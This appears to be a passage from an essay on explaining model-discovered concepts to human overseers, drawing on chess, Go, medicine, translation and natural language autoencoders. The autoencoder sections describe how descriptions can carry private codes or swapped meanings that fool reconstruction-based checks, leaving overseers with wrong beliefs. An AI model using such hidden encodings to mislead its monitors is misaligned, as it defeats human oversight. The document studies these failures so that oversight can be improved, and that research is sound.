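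One of the concepts illustrates what a grandmaster had to learn. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, which invites Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still have the better position, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

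In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen quietly to d2. In one continuation, it later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster called this pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four new ones afterwards.

The lack of improvement on five concepts is harder to interpret. The later puzzles may have been harder, the grandmasters may have overthought them, or people may be unable to learn these concepts from a handful of examples. Each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one unusually hard position can change the score by 25 percentage points.

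### What the examples leave open

Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the bishop's detour and the quiet queen move have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often while improving the placement of White's pieces. They also measured how the vector relates to named chess concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but neither the description nor these links give a rule for recognising the concept in new positions.

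Quine's example of *gavagai* shows why it is hard to infer a rule from examples. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. Quine argued that even knowing everything about how the speakers behave would leave more than one translation open.

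This ambiguity is mostly harmless for overseers. Rabbits and attached rabbit parts appear in the same places, so a linguist who chose the wrong meaning would still know when to expect the word. A greater risk is that two rules agree on every example the overseers have seen but disagree on a later one.

There are always many rules that fit the examples. Suppose a model sorts only 20 kinds of passage, and a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each kind. There are then $2^{20}$ possible rules, or about a million. Each example settles the answer for one kind, so after four examples of different kinds, $2^{16}$ rules, or 65,536, still fit.

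People settle on a rule that seems natural to them, often one they already know, without considering every other rule that fits the examples. Anyone who saw only the Quora sentences for BERT's neuron 221, for example, would have decided that it was about the meaning of songs. Similarly, a grandmaster might learn to "make a quiet move before attacking", which would solve some of the puzzles without being AlphaZero's concept. The grandmasters were especially likely to do this because nobody told them which puzzles belonged together.

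Examples therefore tend to distort a concept in the same direction as the nearest human word does. A label at least lets the overseer see which human concept the explanation relies on, whereas each reader of the examples may choose a different one without saying so.

### Choosing examples that rule something out

Teachers can reduce this risk through their choice of examples. The hypothetical component from earlier tracks knowingly false statements, though people might label it "deception". The table shows what three candidate rules for this component predict about four passages.

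| Passage | Component fires | "Deception" | "Fraud" | "Knowingly false statement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler lies to a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A guest lies about liking a present | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A seller hides a fee without saying anything false | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An actor speaks a line he knows is false | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A reader could see 50 examples like the swindler and still believe any of the three rules. The guest example rules out "fraud", and either the seller or the actor example rules out "deception". The highest-scoring passages are often like the swindler example, so a reader can find a page of them convincing but learn very little from it.

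The most informative examples come in pairs that differ in one respect and fall on opposite sides of the concept's boundary. In the bishop puzzle, for instance, the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 and loses without it, so the pawn must matter. Similarly, passages that score just above and just below a component's threshold show where the boundary lies, which the strongest examples can't do.

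Modest evidence suggests that contrasts help people learn. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Warren and colleagues taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol content. Some learners saw counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result. They got 63.6 per cent of new cases right, compared with 61.4 per cent for learners who saw causal explanations and 59.0 per cent for a control group. The gain is small, and the learners were studying a known formula, not a concept that a model had discovered.

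Teachers can rule out only the misunderstandings they have thought of, so learners may do better if they choose some of the contrasts themselves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for models that can talk. A model would give a person examples of, say, a superhuman chess concept and write quizzes to find gaps in her understanding. Researchers would then measure how accurately she identifies the concept in new positions. A language model that writes the quizzes could introduce its own errors, so the final test has to rely on the component's actual scores.

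### Concepts that never reached the grandmasters

The grandmasters' success on eight of 13 concepts is weak evidence about AlphaZero's other concepts, because Schut and colleagues had selected the 13 for being teachable. Many of the vectors they discarded may have represented ordinary chess, since the 20 per cent rule excludes a concept if even weak versions of AlphaZero already play its positions well. The 97.6 per cent figure therefore does not show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding.

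A concept could also pass the filter and still be too hard for people, because the student networks started out much closer to the teacher than any grandmaster does. They had the same design as AlphaZero and differed only in how long they had trained. The method was also limited to concepts that a single sparse direction can represent, and it assumed that one concept explains each plan.

Some of what human chess vocabulary misses appears to be important. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. This suggests that human chess vocabulary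 covers less of what the deeper layers do, though it doesn't show that they contain concepts people couldn't learn.

### What Go players picked up

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines than the four grandmasters had. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research that found human players improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for a change in style across professional games from 1980 to 2026 in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026).

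The researchers measured "strategic tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another. For each position, they placed a stone at random, had a Go program re-estimate who would control each area, and repeated this many times. They assigned strong links to areas whose estimates shifted together, then combined the links into a single number, which is high when one move can affect many areas.

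Tension in professional games rose over the period and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory. The professionals seem to have learned to leave more of the board unresolved, as strong programs do. Ordinary improvement alone does not explain the rise, because higher-ranked players have lower tension than lower-ranked ones. The professionals had not copied superficial habits either, since programs in computer tournaments tend to play far from the previous move, while modern professionals play slightly closer to it than their predecessors did.

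The study is observational, however, and the rise began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues note that earlier Go programs were improving by then, but they have no direct evidence of what players learned from those programs. Professionals might also have memorised the programs' moves without understanding the reasons for them, which the researchers raise as a risk of learning from AI.

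### What doctors learned

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) included the comparison groups that the chess study lacked. Participants diagnosed cancer in 15 cases with an AI system's help and then continued without it. One group had seen only highlighted nodules and the system's estimate of how likely they were to be malignant. This group got 82.4 per cent of the later cases right, compared with 77.8 per cent for people who had never had help. The examples alone had taught the first group something, even though the system had not told them which features to look for. A group that had received fuller assistance got 87.7 per cent right.

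*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports similar gains among junior radiologists and trainees. In four examinations on the same 200 cases, one group that trained with an AI system detected between 68 and 72 per cent of the clefts, while its comparison group detected between 55 and 63 per cent. *L-WISE* (2024) used a model to select training images by difficulty and to exaggerate the features that distinguish each category. Novices who learned from these images, some of whom were learning to classify tissue samples and skin lesions, became more accurate and finished training in 20 to 23 per cent less time.

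In all three cases, the models only helped to teach categories that doctors already had. Two other lines of work come closer to teaching a model's own concept. Ophthalmologists can't normally tell from a photograph of a retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman, but neural networks can. Researchers used a network to identify features that differ between the sexes, then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. Before the training, the ophthalmologists performed at chance level, no better than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, they did much better.

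The other case comes from colorectal cancer, where researchers had a model group small patches of tissue by appearance. One group was strongly associated with a poor prognosis. It showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat, so they named it the tumour adipose feature. People could identify it with 87 to 96 per cent accuracy. Pathologists later learned to score it consistently, and their scores separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients in a new set of cases. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* also reports that, among 196 patients, a deep-learning system gave higher risk scores to those whose tumours had the feature.

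Pathologists could learn this feature partly because its description refers to tumour cells and fat, which they already know. Other groups of image patches may have no such description. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used the same kind of grouping and found that inflamed fat was the best predictor of whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers warn that the patches in a group may vary too much for one precise definition to fit them all. Examples may then be the only way to teach the group, but the variety also makes it harder for a learner to guess from a few patches what the rest look like.

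Researchers are unlikely to run out of candidate concepts. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They found 397 features that predicted later disease, and most of the associations held up in other groups of patients. Nearly half of the features from the scans did not appear consistently in the radiologists' reports. Radiologists may see some of these features but not think them worth writing down, and they may not yet have learned to see others.

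## Testing whether the explanation conveyed the concept

An overseer can misunderstand a name, a description or a set of examples and still feel sure she has understood it. Survey researchers face the same risk when they have a questionnaire translated into a language they can't read. For decades their usual check has been back-translation, in which a second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the questionnaire back into its first language. A reviewer then compares the result with the original.

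### What back-translation catches and misses

Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, describes how medical researchers use back-translation. Two translators independently translate an English questionnaire, and someone merges their versions into one. Two other translators turn the merged version back into English, and a reviewer discusses any differences from the original with the person who merged the translations. Later steps include trying the translated questionnaire on a few patients.

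A company used this procedure to translate 37 health questionnaires from English into Ukrainian, with 1,321 items in total, such as questions, instructions and answer options. The reviewer queried 43 per cent of the items, and 10 per cent of all items changed as a result, so about three in four queries led to no change. For example, "Have you felt very restless?" became a question about "significant anxiety" in one English back-translation and about feeling "very concerned" in the other. The reviewer asked for a closer word, but the translator insisted that the Ukrainian was adequate. The English versions alone were not enough to tell whether the reviewer or the translator was right.

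Errors that back-translation fails to reveal do more harm than false alarms, which waste time. In *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, Dept gives the example of a question about how often the police catch people who commit house burglaries. The literal Slovak translation covered only houses, so it left out burglaries in flats. A back-translator would have returned "house burglaries", and the reviewer would have seen nothing wrong.

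When two translators share a convention, a back-translation can match the original wording even though the meaning has changed. *Freund*, *friend* and *amigo* are the accepted translations of one another, but *Equivalence in Cross Cultural Research* cites the observation that Germans keep the word for a few people they have been close to for a long time, Americans use it much more widely, and Mexicans may apply it to strangers. If both translators have learned that *amigo* means "friend", a question about friends will be unchanged after translation into Spanish and back, although Americans and Mexicans will be answering different questions.

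*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) examined records from a 2012 European survey on quality of life. When additional people compared the back-translations with the original, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Direct checks of the translations by native speakers showed that back-translation had raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

*Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* reports a comparison of four French versions of a questionnaire, made with and without back-translation and with and without review by an expert committee. The researchers assigned the versions at random to about 4,000 patients. The versions had similar statistical properties, but 15 bilingual judges preferred those that a committee had reviewed. The researchers concluded that back-translation has a moderate impact, while a committee helps to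 keep the content accurate.

The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines by Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) advise a team to discuss at least two independent translations and then test the result on respondents. Unlike back-translation, which the guidelines no longer recommend, testing on respondents provides evidence from the people who have to understand the text.

### The same weakness in an autoencoder

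A natural language autoencoder makes a similar round trip, from an activation to the verbalizer's English and back through the reconstructor.

Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before doing anything else. The table shows what would happen to an activation of (0.6, 0.8) from a model that expects a reward for choosing even numbers.

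| | Ordinary pair | Swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Expects a reward for even numbers" | "Expects a penalty for even numbers" |
| Text after the reconstructor's exchange | No exchange | "Expects a reward for even numbers" |
| Reconstructed activation | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Squared error | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| What an overseer would predict | The model will favour even numbers | The model will avoid even numbers |

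The score is the same for both pairs, but the overseer who reads the second description will predict the opposite of what the model does.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that this holds for any such exchange. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ a rule that replaces every text with another in a way that can be undone. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

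$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

Here $\circ$ means applying the operation on its right first. The reconstructed activations do not change, so no score based on them changes either. But an overseer doesn't know the rule and can't undo it. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that she will learn anything true.

The proof does not show that real autoencoders swap their words. The warm start and the penalty for changing style make a wholesale swap unlikely. But if the words keep their usual meanings, it is because of these precautions, since the reconstruction score would be just as high without them.

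Paraphrasing the descriptions might not expose a swap either. If the reconstructor exchanged only the two words, changing "penalty" to "punishment" would disrupt the swap and lower the score. But if it had learned to reverse any mention of rewards or punishments, the score would stay high and the reader would still be wrong.

Evidence from trained autoencoders also suggests that the score can miss large differences in the text. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one verbalizer on implausible descriptions. Its fraction of variance explained reached 0.68, close to the standard version's 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the standard version's.

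Šekrst and Geld argue that a check on an explanation should be independent of the explanation, and that a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer isn't independent. They contrast it with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced internal features that seemed to stand for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had misread the features, they would have had no reason to expect Sacramento.

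Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder this way. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of a model's activation and added the resulting difference to the activation, which changed the model's outputs. The test offers some protection against the swap above, because a swapped reconstructor would have pushed the model in the wrong direction. Šekrst and Geld object, as they did to the descriptions about being tested, that a state can affect the model's choice without being a belief.

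### Claims that the score ignores

An autoencoder can also earn a high score by getting the gist right and inventing the details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of ordinary web text and replaced each one, on its own, with a false alternative. If the reconstructor relied on a claim, changing it should have made the reconstruction worse:

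$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $z$ is the description, $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ changed, and $r$ is the reconstruction quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The original descriptions scored 0.84. Only 2.1 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2 per cent by more than 0.02. These figures are lower bounds. In a related test, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the main audit missed as much, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would be 7 or 8 per cent, which is still small.

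The audit shows that the score gives almost no reason to believe any particular claim. It does not show that 98 per cent of the claims were false, because a claim can be true even if the reconstructor does not use it. Part of the problem lies in the activations. Simple probes recovered specific facts from them about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist, so the verbalizer may often have had no detail to report.

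To see what happens when the detail is present, Dingeto built two small artificial worlds, one of stories and one of marketplace scenes, by filling in fixed templates. All five standard training runs produced private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor still relies on. For instance, a verbalizer might call a key red whenever a story is set in a harbour, and the reconstructor might learn to read "red" as "harbour". The share of statements that the reconstructor relied on exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

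Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output revealed the codes. For the coded details, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

This resembles hiring a back-translator who has never worked with the first translator, and it has the same limit. It catches a code that only two models share, but it would miss a misleading convention that every reconstructor learns from the same kind of training, the equivalent of "*amigo* means friend".

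### Recognising the conversation but missing the details

Denamganaï directly measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions. The test used released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with about 95 real conversations for each. A language model wrote short true accounts of aspects of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example "trademark" to "copyright". Readers had to rank the true account above the false versions.

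Some rivals are easy to reject without any evidence, perhaps because they all share an odd phrase. To allow for this, Denamganaï also gave each reader the evidence from a different conversation and used the resulting score as a floor:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The score is the share of rival accounts that the reader ranks below the true one. A reader who scores 0.7 with the right evidence and 0.6 with the wrong evidence gains 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, or 25 per cent.

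Readers were good at identification, which means knowing which conversation a description belongs to. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the gains for Qwen ranged from 58 to 74 per cent, whether they came from the descriptions or from the activation through the autoencoder's own reconstructor. On discrimination, which means telling a true account from a similar false one, a language model that read the descriptions gained only 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma. It gained 92 to 100 per cent when it read the transcript instead.

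Private codes do not explain the failure. With Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor from the other autoencoder did no worse than the one trained with them. Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage, but it also discriminated poorly. Other methods of describing the activation did no better. An activation oracle prompted with "Describe this text" produced a gain of 19 per cent, and a list of likely tokens produced at most 7 per cent.

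The comparison puts the verbalizers at a slight disadvantage. They received only one activation, taken near the end of the conversation, and even methods that worked on that activation directly gained no more than about 30 per cent, so some details may have been missing from it or hard to extract. An overseer who has the transcript also doesn't need a description to find out whether the conversation mentions trademarks.

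A second experiment tested whether the descriptions showed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript could not settle this, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint to find out. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a language model reading them recovered little of the information. This failure is more serious because overseers use descriptions to learn what the transcript can't show them.

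### Repairing the training

If the score rewards the wrong thing, more training may make the descriptions worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and had language models judge the descriptions in three ways. One judge saw only the description and answered questions about the text. Another compared each claim with the text, and a third looked for unclear or repetitive writing.

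As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions, but unsupported claims and writing faults also increased. Reconstruction quality correlated with a combined measure of these two problems at between 0.78 and 0.96. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, 76 to 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Some of these claims could have been accurate descriptions of the model's predictions about later text, since the judge could check them only against the preceding text.

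Lek and colleagues also found that the reward can give the verbalizer no credit for a true and useful description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the verbalizer correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions and average to zero, so the reconstructor's smallest possible expected error is the same as with no description.

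Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to identify the right one, so the verbalizer earns a reward for including it. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, and produced fewer writing faults. Flow-NLA still doesn't check claims against the text, so the verbalizer can still earn a reward for false wording that helps the reconstructor.

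Bazzani and Mossing added such a check in the short final stage of training described earlier. They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions, because some secret words were easier to recover from early layers. These changes improved results on most of their tests. They did not help the verbalizer reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither did training beyond the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. But the probe in Denamganaï's experiment detected a hint's influence, so that can't be true of every model and task.

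Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, verbalizers stated the chosen facts truthfully only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, but a separate probe could reliably distinguish true claims from false ones. Because somebody has to choose the facts in advance, this method can't help with a concept that nobody has thought of.

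### Comparing what readers believe

A better criterion is what the reader comes to believe. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied programs that had learned to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, each program had to drive a car across a junction without seeing the other's car. No bilingual speaker could translate the messages, so the paper defined a good translation as one that leaves the listener with the same beliefs about the sender's situation as the original message would.

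Let $x_a$ be the sender's situation and $x_b$ the listener's. The belief that a message $m$ produces is the probability it gives to each possible situation of the sender:

$$\beta(m, x_b) = p(x_a \mid m, x_b)$$

The quality of an English phrase $w$ as a translation of $m$ is the average difference between the beliefs that the two produce:

$$q(m, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(m, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(w, x_b)\big)\big]$$

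$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The average covers situations in which both messages are likely. The best translation has the lowest $q$.

In the example of the swapped words, suppose a listener who understood the activation perfectly would put the chance that the model expects a reward at 90 per cent. If an overseer puts it at 80 per cent after reading a description, that description has a $q$ of about 0.04. If she puts it at 10 per cent after reading the swapped description, $q$ is about 1.76. The two descriptions could have the same reconstruction score despite this difference in $q$.

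Andreas and colleagues also considered judging a translation by what the listener does. They describe a language with a name for each of three shapes and another with only two words, for "few sides" and "many sides". The listener must choose a lever based on the shape's size. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but in their example only "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever. A translator who cared only about the action would therefore have to mislead the listener. Plug-in evaluation of new words has a similar weakness.

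Accurate beliefs also limit how much reward the listener loses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $q$ is at most $D$, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ on average compared with one who knows the sender's language. For the description with a $q$ of 0.04, the loss is at most about 0.28. The proof covers a simplified game with one message and one action.

The results for the driving game were modest. The researchers tested the translations on a simulated human listener, which had to work out which of two situations a car was in. It was right 57 per cent of the time with translations chosen by belief matching, 50 per cent with random ones, and 45 per cent when the researchers chose the phrase most likely to accompany the message. With messages from human players, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Belief matching also did best in two simpler games,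 about colours and birds.

The method picks from phrases people have already used, so when English has no exact phrase for a concept, it returns the nearest one. But if even the best phrase has a high $q$, the researchers know that something is missing. The larger obstacle for model concepts is that nobody has a complete list of the situations an activation might represent.

### A prediction test for overseers

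Overseers can avoid this problem by using new passages as the situations and their own predictions as the beliefs. The psychologist Richard Brislin, whom survey researchers often cite in support of back-translation, suggested something similar in 1970. Tyupa quotes his view that one can demonstrate equivalence by studying how people respond to the original and to the translation. For a model concept, this means comparing how the model sorts the passages with how an overseer who has read the explanation expects it to sort them.

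The choice of passages can determine the result. The hypothetical component from earlier seemed to track knowingly false statements, although its nearest label was "deception". The table shows how well two readers would predict the component if each applied her description perfectly.

| Passages in the test | "Deception" | "Knowingly false statement" |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 95% | 99% |
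| Only those where the component and "deception" disagree | 0% | 90% |
| Equal numbers where both apply, only the component fires, only "deception" applies, and neither applies | 50% | 94% |

On a random sample of passages, the wrong label looks nearly as good as the better description, because most of the passages are irrelevant to both. If the test includes only passages on which the label and the description disagree, a reader could get everything right by working out what "deception" implies and giving the opposite answer. The balanced test prevents both problems, and a reader who relies on "deception" does no better than chance on it.

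To run the test, researchers would:

1. Record how the model treats the new passages before anyone makes a prediction.
2. Assign people at random to receive the full explanation, only the nearest human word, or no explanation.
3. Ask each person whether the component will fire on each passage, and how sure she is.
4. Score the answers against what the model did, even where the model was wrong about the world.
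5. Repeat the test with the model's outputs, for example by asking what it will write when researchers strengthen the component.

The group without an explanation serves the same purpose as Denamganaï's floor. If the component happens to fire on the most dramatic passages, people might guess many answers correctly without knowing the concept. The group given only the nearest word shows whether the rest of the explanation helped.

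The test can also show whether errors come from the description itself or from readers misunderstanding it. If readers of "knowingly false statement" score close to 94 per cent, they have understood the description, and the remaining errors come from the description itself. If they score 70 per cent, the wording has probably misled them. Asking readers how sure they are matters because people who learned new slang tended to overrate how well they used it.

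### Studies of prediction

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) used the fourth step with a vision model that classifies birds. Participants saw an explanation and chose a species, and the answer counted as a successful prediction if it matched the model's choice, whether or not the model was right. The study scored this separately from recognising the bird, since someone may know the species and still fail to predict the model's mistake. With the study's own method, confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when participants were correct and 2.32 when they were not.

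In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people and language models predicted a model's behaviour first without its explanations and then with them. Comparing each person's predictions across the two rounds removes differences in ability, but people may also improve through practice. A separate group that predicted twice without explanations would reveal any such improvement. The model was explaining its own answers, so the study does not test whether people can learn a concept found in its activations.

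Most other recent work uses language models as the readers. In *Would this change your answer?*, an AI agent read a transcript and estimated the chance that a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an autoencoder's descriptions or labelled features up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that none of these tools improved the predictions over using the transcript alone. They point out that anyone with access to the model could run the changed prompt, so the predictions are useful only as a test of understanding.

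*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one stand-in reader with explanations and another without them, and measures the value of the explanations by the difference in accuracy. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that when a language model used explanations to predict another model's answers, the information in them mattered more than their fluency, and fluent explanations did not necessarily help.

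Language models are cheap enough to use for testing thousands of explanations, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can work out the answer without using the explanation. Researchers should therefore check them against people, as Andreas and colleagues did. Their simulated listener agreed with people 83 per cent of the time about colours and 77 per cent about birds and driving.

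Testing explanations on people is most important for concepts with no human name, because a language model may understand an explanation that people do not. For instance, Gemini gave much shorter replies when Hewitt and colleagues asked it for a "lack answer". The term could therefore have passed a test that used Gemini as the reader, even though an overseer would learn almost nothing from it.

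## Combining the strategies and keeping explanations current

An explanation for an overseer can combine a name for the concept, a description and examples, just as translators often combine strategies. Peter Newmark, in *A Textbook of Translation* (1988), calls the use of two procedures for one problem a couplet. For example, a translator can keep the French word *baccalauréat* and add that it is a school leaving exam. The addition can be very short, as in *Translation Procedures*, where "Debrecen" becomes "the city of Debrecen, in West Hungary".

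*Couplet Translation Procedures in the Translation of Indonesian Culinary Names* (Mahmud, 2021) examines the food and drink in an Indonesian novel and its translation. Every couplet included the original Indonesian word. The descriptions mostly gave the ingredients, followed by the taste or appearance. The study doesn't show whether readers understood the dishes any better, but both parts seem useful. The description gives readers a first idea of the dish, and the borrowed word lets them recognise it when it comes up again.

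A couplet for the hypothetical component that fires on both jokes and lies might be "deception$_M$ (any statement the speaker knows is false, even if it deceives nobody)".

### A record for each concept

Terminologists, who compile specialist vocabularies, need more room than a gloss provides. They usually keep one record per concept, with the term, a definition, a sentence showing the term in use, and near-equivalents in other languages. They can also note how a near-equivalent differs. For *baccalauréat*, they might list "A levels" and note that English pupils usually take only about three subjects.

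An entry for a model concept also needs test results and the model's version. The table shows such an entry for "likely", the word that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma. A dash marks information that is still missing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Marked label | likely$_M$ |
| Model version | Gemma-3-4B-IT, with an added embedding |
| Definition | An answer that Gemini rates as more probable per byte than a reference answer, by at least 0.03 nats |
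| Nearest human word | Perhaps "short", but nobody has compared the two using people's judgements |
| Known differences | Some answers are "likely" without being short |
| Typical examples | — |
| Borderline examples | — |
| Tests on the model | 67% of answers were "likely" on request, against 28% with five examples in the prompt |
| Tests on readers | — |
| Results on later versions | — |

The definition needs some unpacking. If $P$ is the probability that Gemini gives to an answer, and a byte is roughly one character of English, an answer is "likely" when

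$$\frac{\log P(\text{answer})}{\text{bytes in answer}} - \frac{\log P(\text{reference})}{\text{bytes in reference}} \ge 0.03$$

A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. Since $e^{0.03}$ is about 1.03, Gemini assigns each byte of a "likely" answer about 3 per cent more probability on average. These differences compound, so if both answers are 500 bytes long, the "likely" one is at least 3 million times as probable as the other.

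The known difference between "likely" and "short" comes from requests that combined "likely" with "numerical", where at least 20 per cent of the answers were "likely" but not short. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked for "likely" alone, 63 per cent of the answers were short, so a reader who thought the word meant "short" would often seem to be right.

This entry has an exact definition but no examples, whereas researchers normally have plenty of examples of a direction found in activations and no exact rule for it. They would record the direction, its layer and the threshold above which it counts as firing, and present any English description as a hypothesis. "Likely" also depends on two models, since replacing the Gemini model that does the scoring could change which answers count, even if Gemma stayed the same.

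### How much explanation is worth writing

Whether a full entry is worth the effort depends on how often the concept comes up, how well the reader would manage without the entry, and what a misunderstanding would cost. As a rough rule, it is worth writing when

$$n\,(p_0 - p_1)\,c > k$$

where $n$ is the number of times overseers will rely on the concept, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of misunderstanding it without and with the entry, $c$ is the cost of each misunderstanding, and $k$ is the cost of writing the entry.

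Suppose the entry takes eight hours to write and lowers the chance of a misunderstanding from 10 to 4 per cent, and each misunderstanding wastes an hour. Over 200 uses, the entry saves 12 hours, so it is worth writing, but over 20 uses it saves just over an hour. If each misunderstanding wastes 40 hours instead, the entry is worth writing even for 20 uses. Nobody has measured these chances for real overseers, so the rule is more useful for deciding which entries to write first than for calculating savings.

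A concept that comes up often deserves a couplet rather than a paraphrase alone, and one that could decide whether a company releases a model deserves an entry with every field filled in. Experts may need less description, like the German readers whose translator left *Cream-Tea* unexplained. But experts may also have firmer associations with a familiar word. A lawyer who reads "fraud" is likely to think of the legal definition, so a marked label may help her more than it helps a novice.

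Experiments support only part of this advice. The case for listing differences is strong, because Huang and colleagues found that even highly rated labels fitted only half the passages that activated their neurons. There is some evidence for combining an explanation with examples, which helped people use new slang. There is also some evidence for testing readers, because the same learners overrated their own messages. The evidence for contrasting examples is weaker, since it comes from one study that found a gain of a few percentage points.

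The marked label, the couplet and the rule about recurring concepts come from the analogy with translation. They are sensible guesses, but the experiments on coined words used models rather than people as readers. Researchers could check whether the couplet helps people by giving some the new word, some the gloss and some both, then comparing their scores on the prediction test.

### Features that do not come back

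An entry is useful only as long as researchers can find the thing it describes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent recurred.

Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models, even though the models themselves had not changed. It also appeared with several autoencoder designs, though some were more stable than others. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

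The features that fail to recur seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. But unstable features from different runs tend to lie in the same small region of activation space, which each autoencoder divides differently, so they are not just noise.

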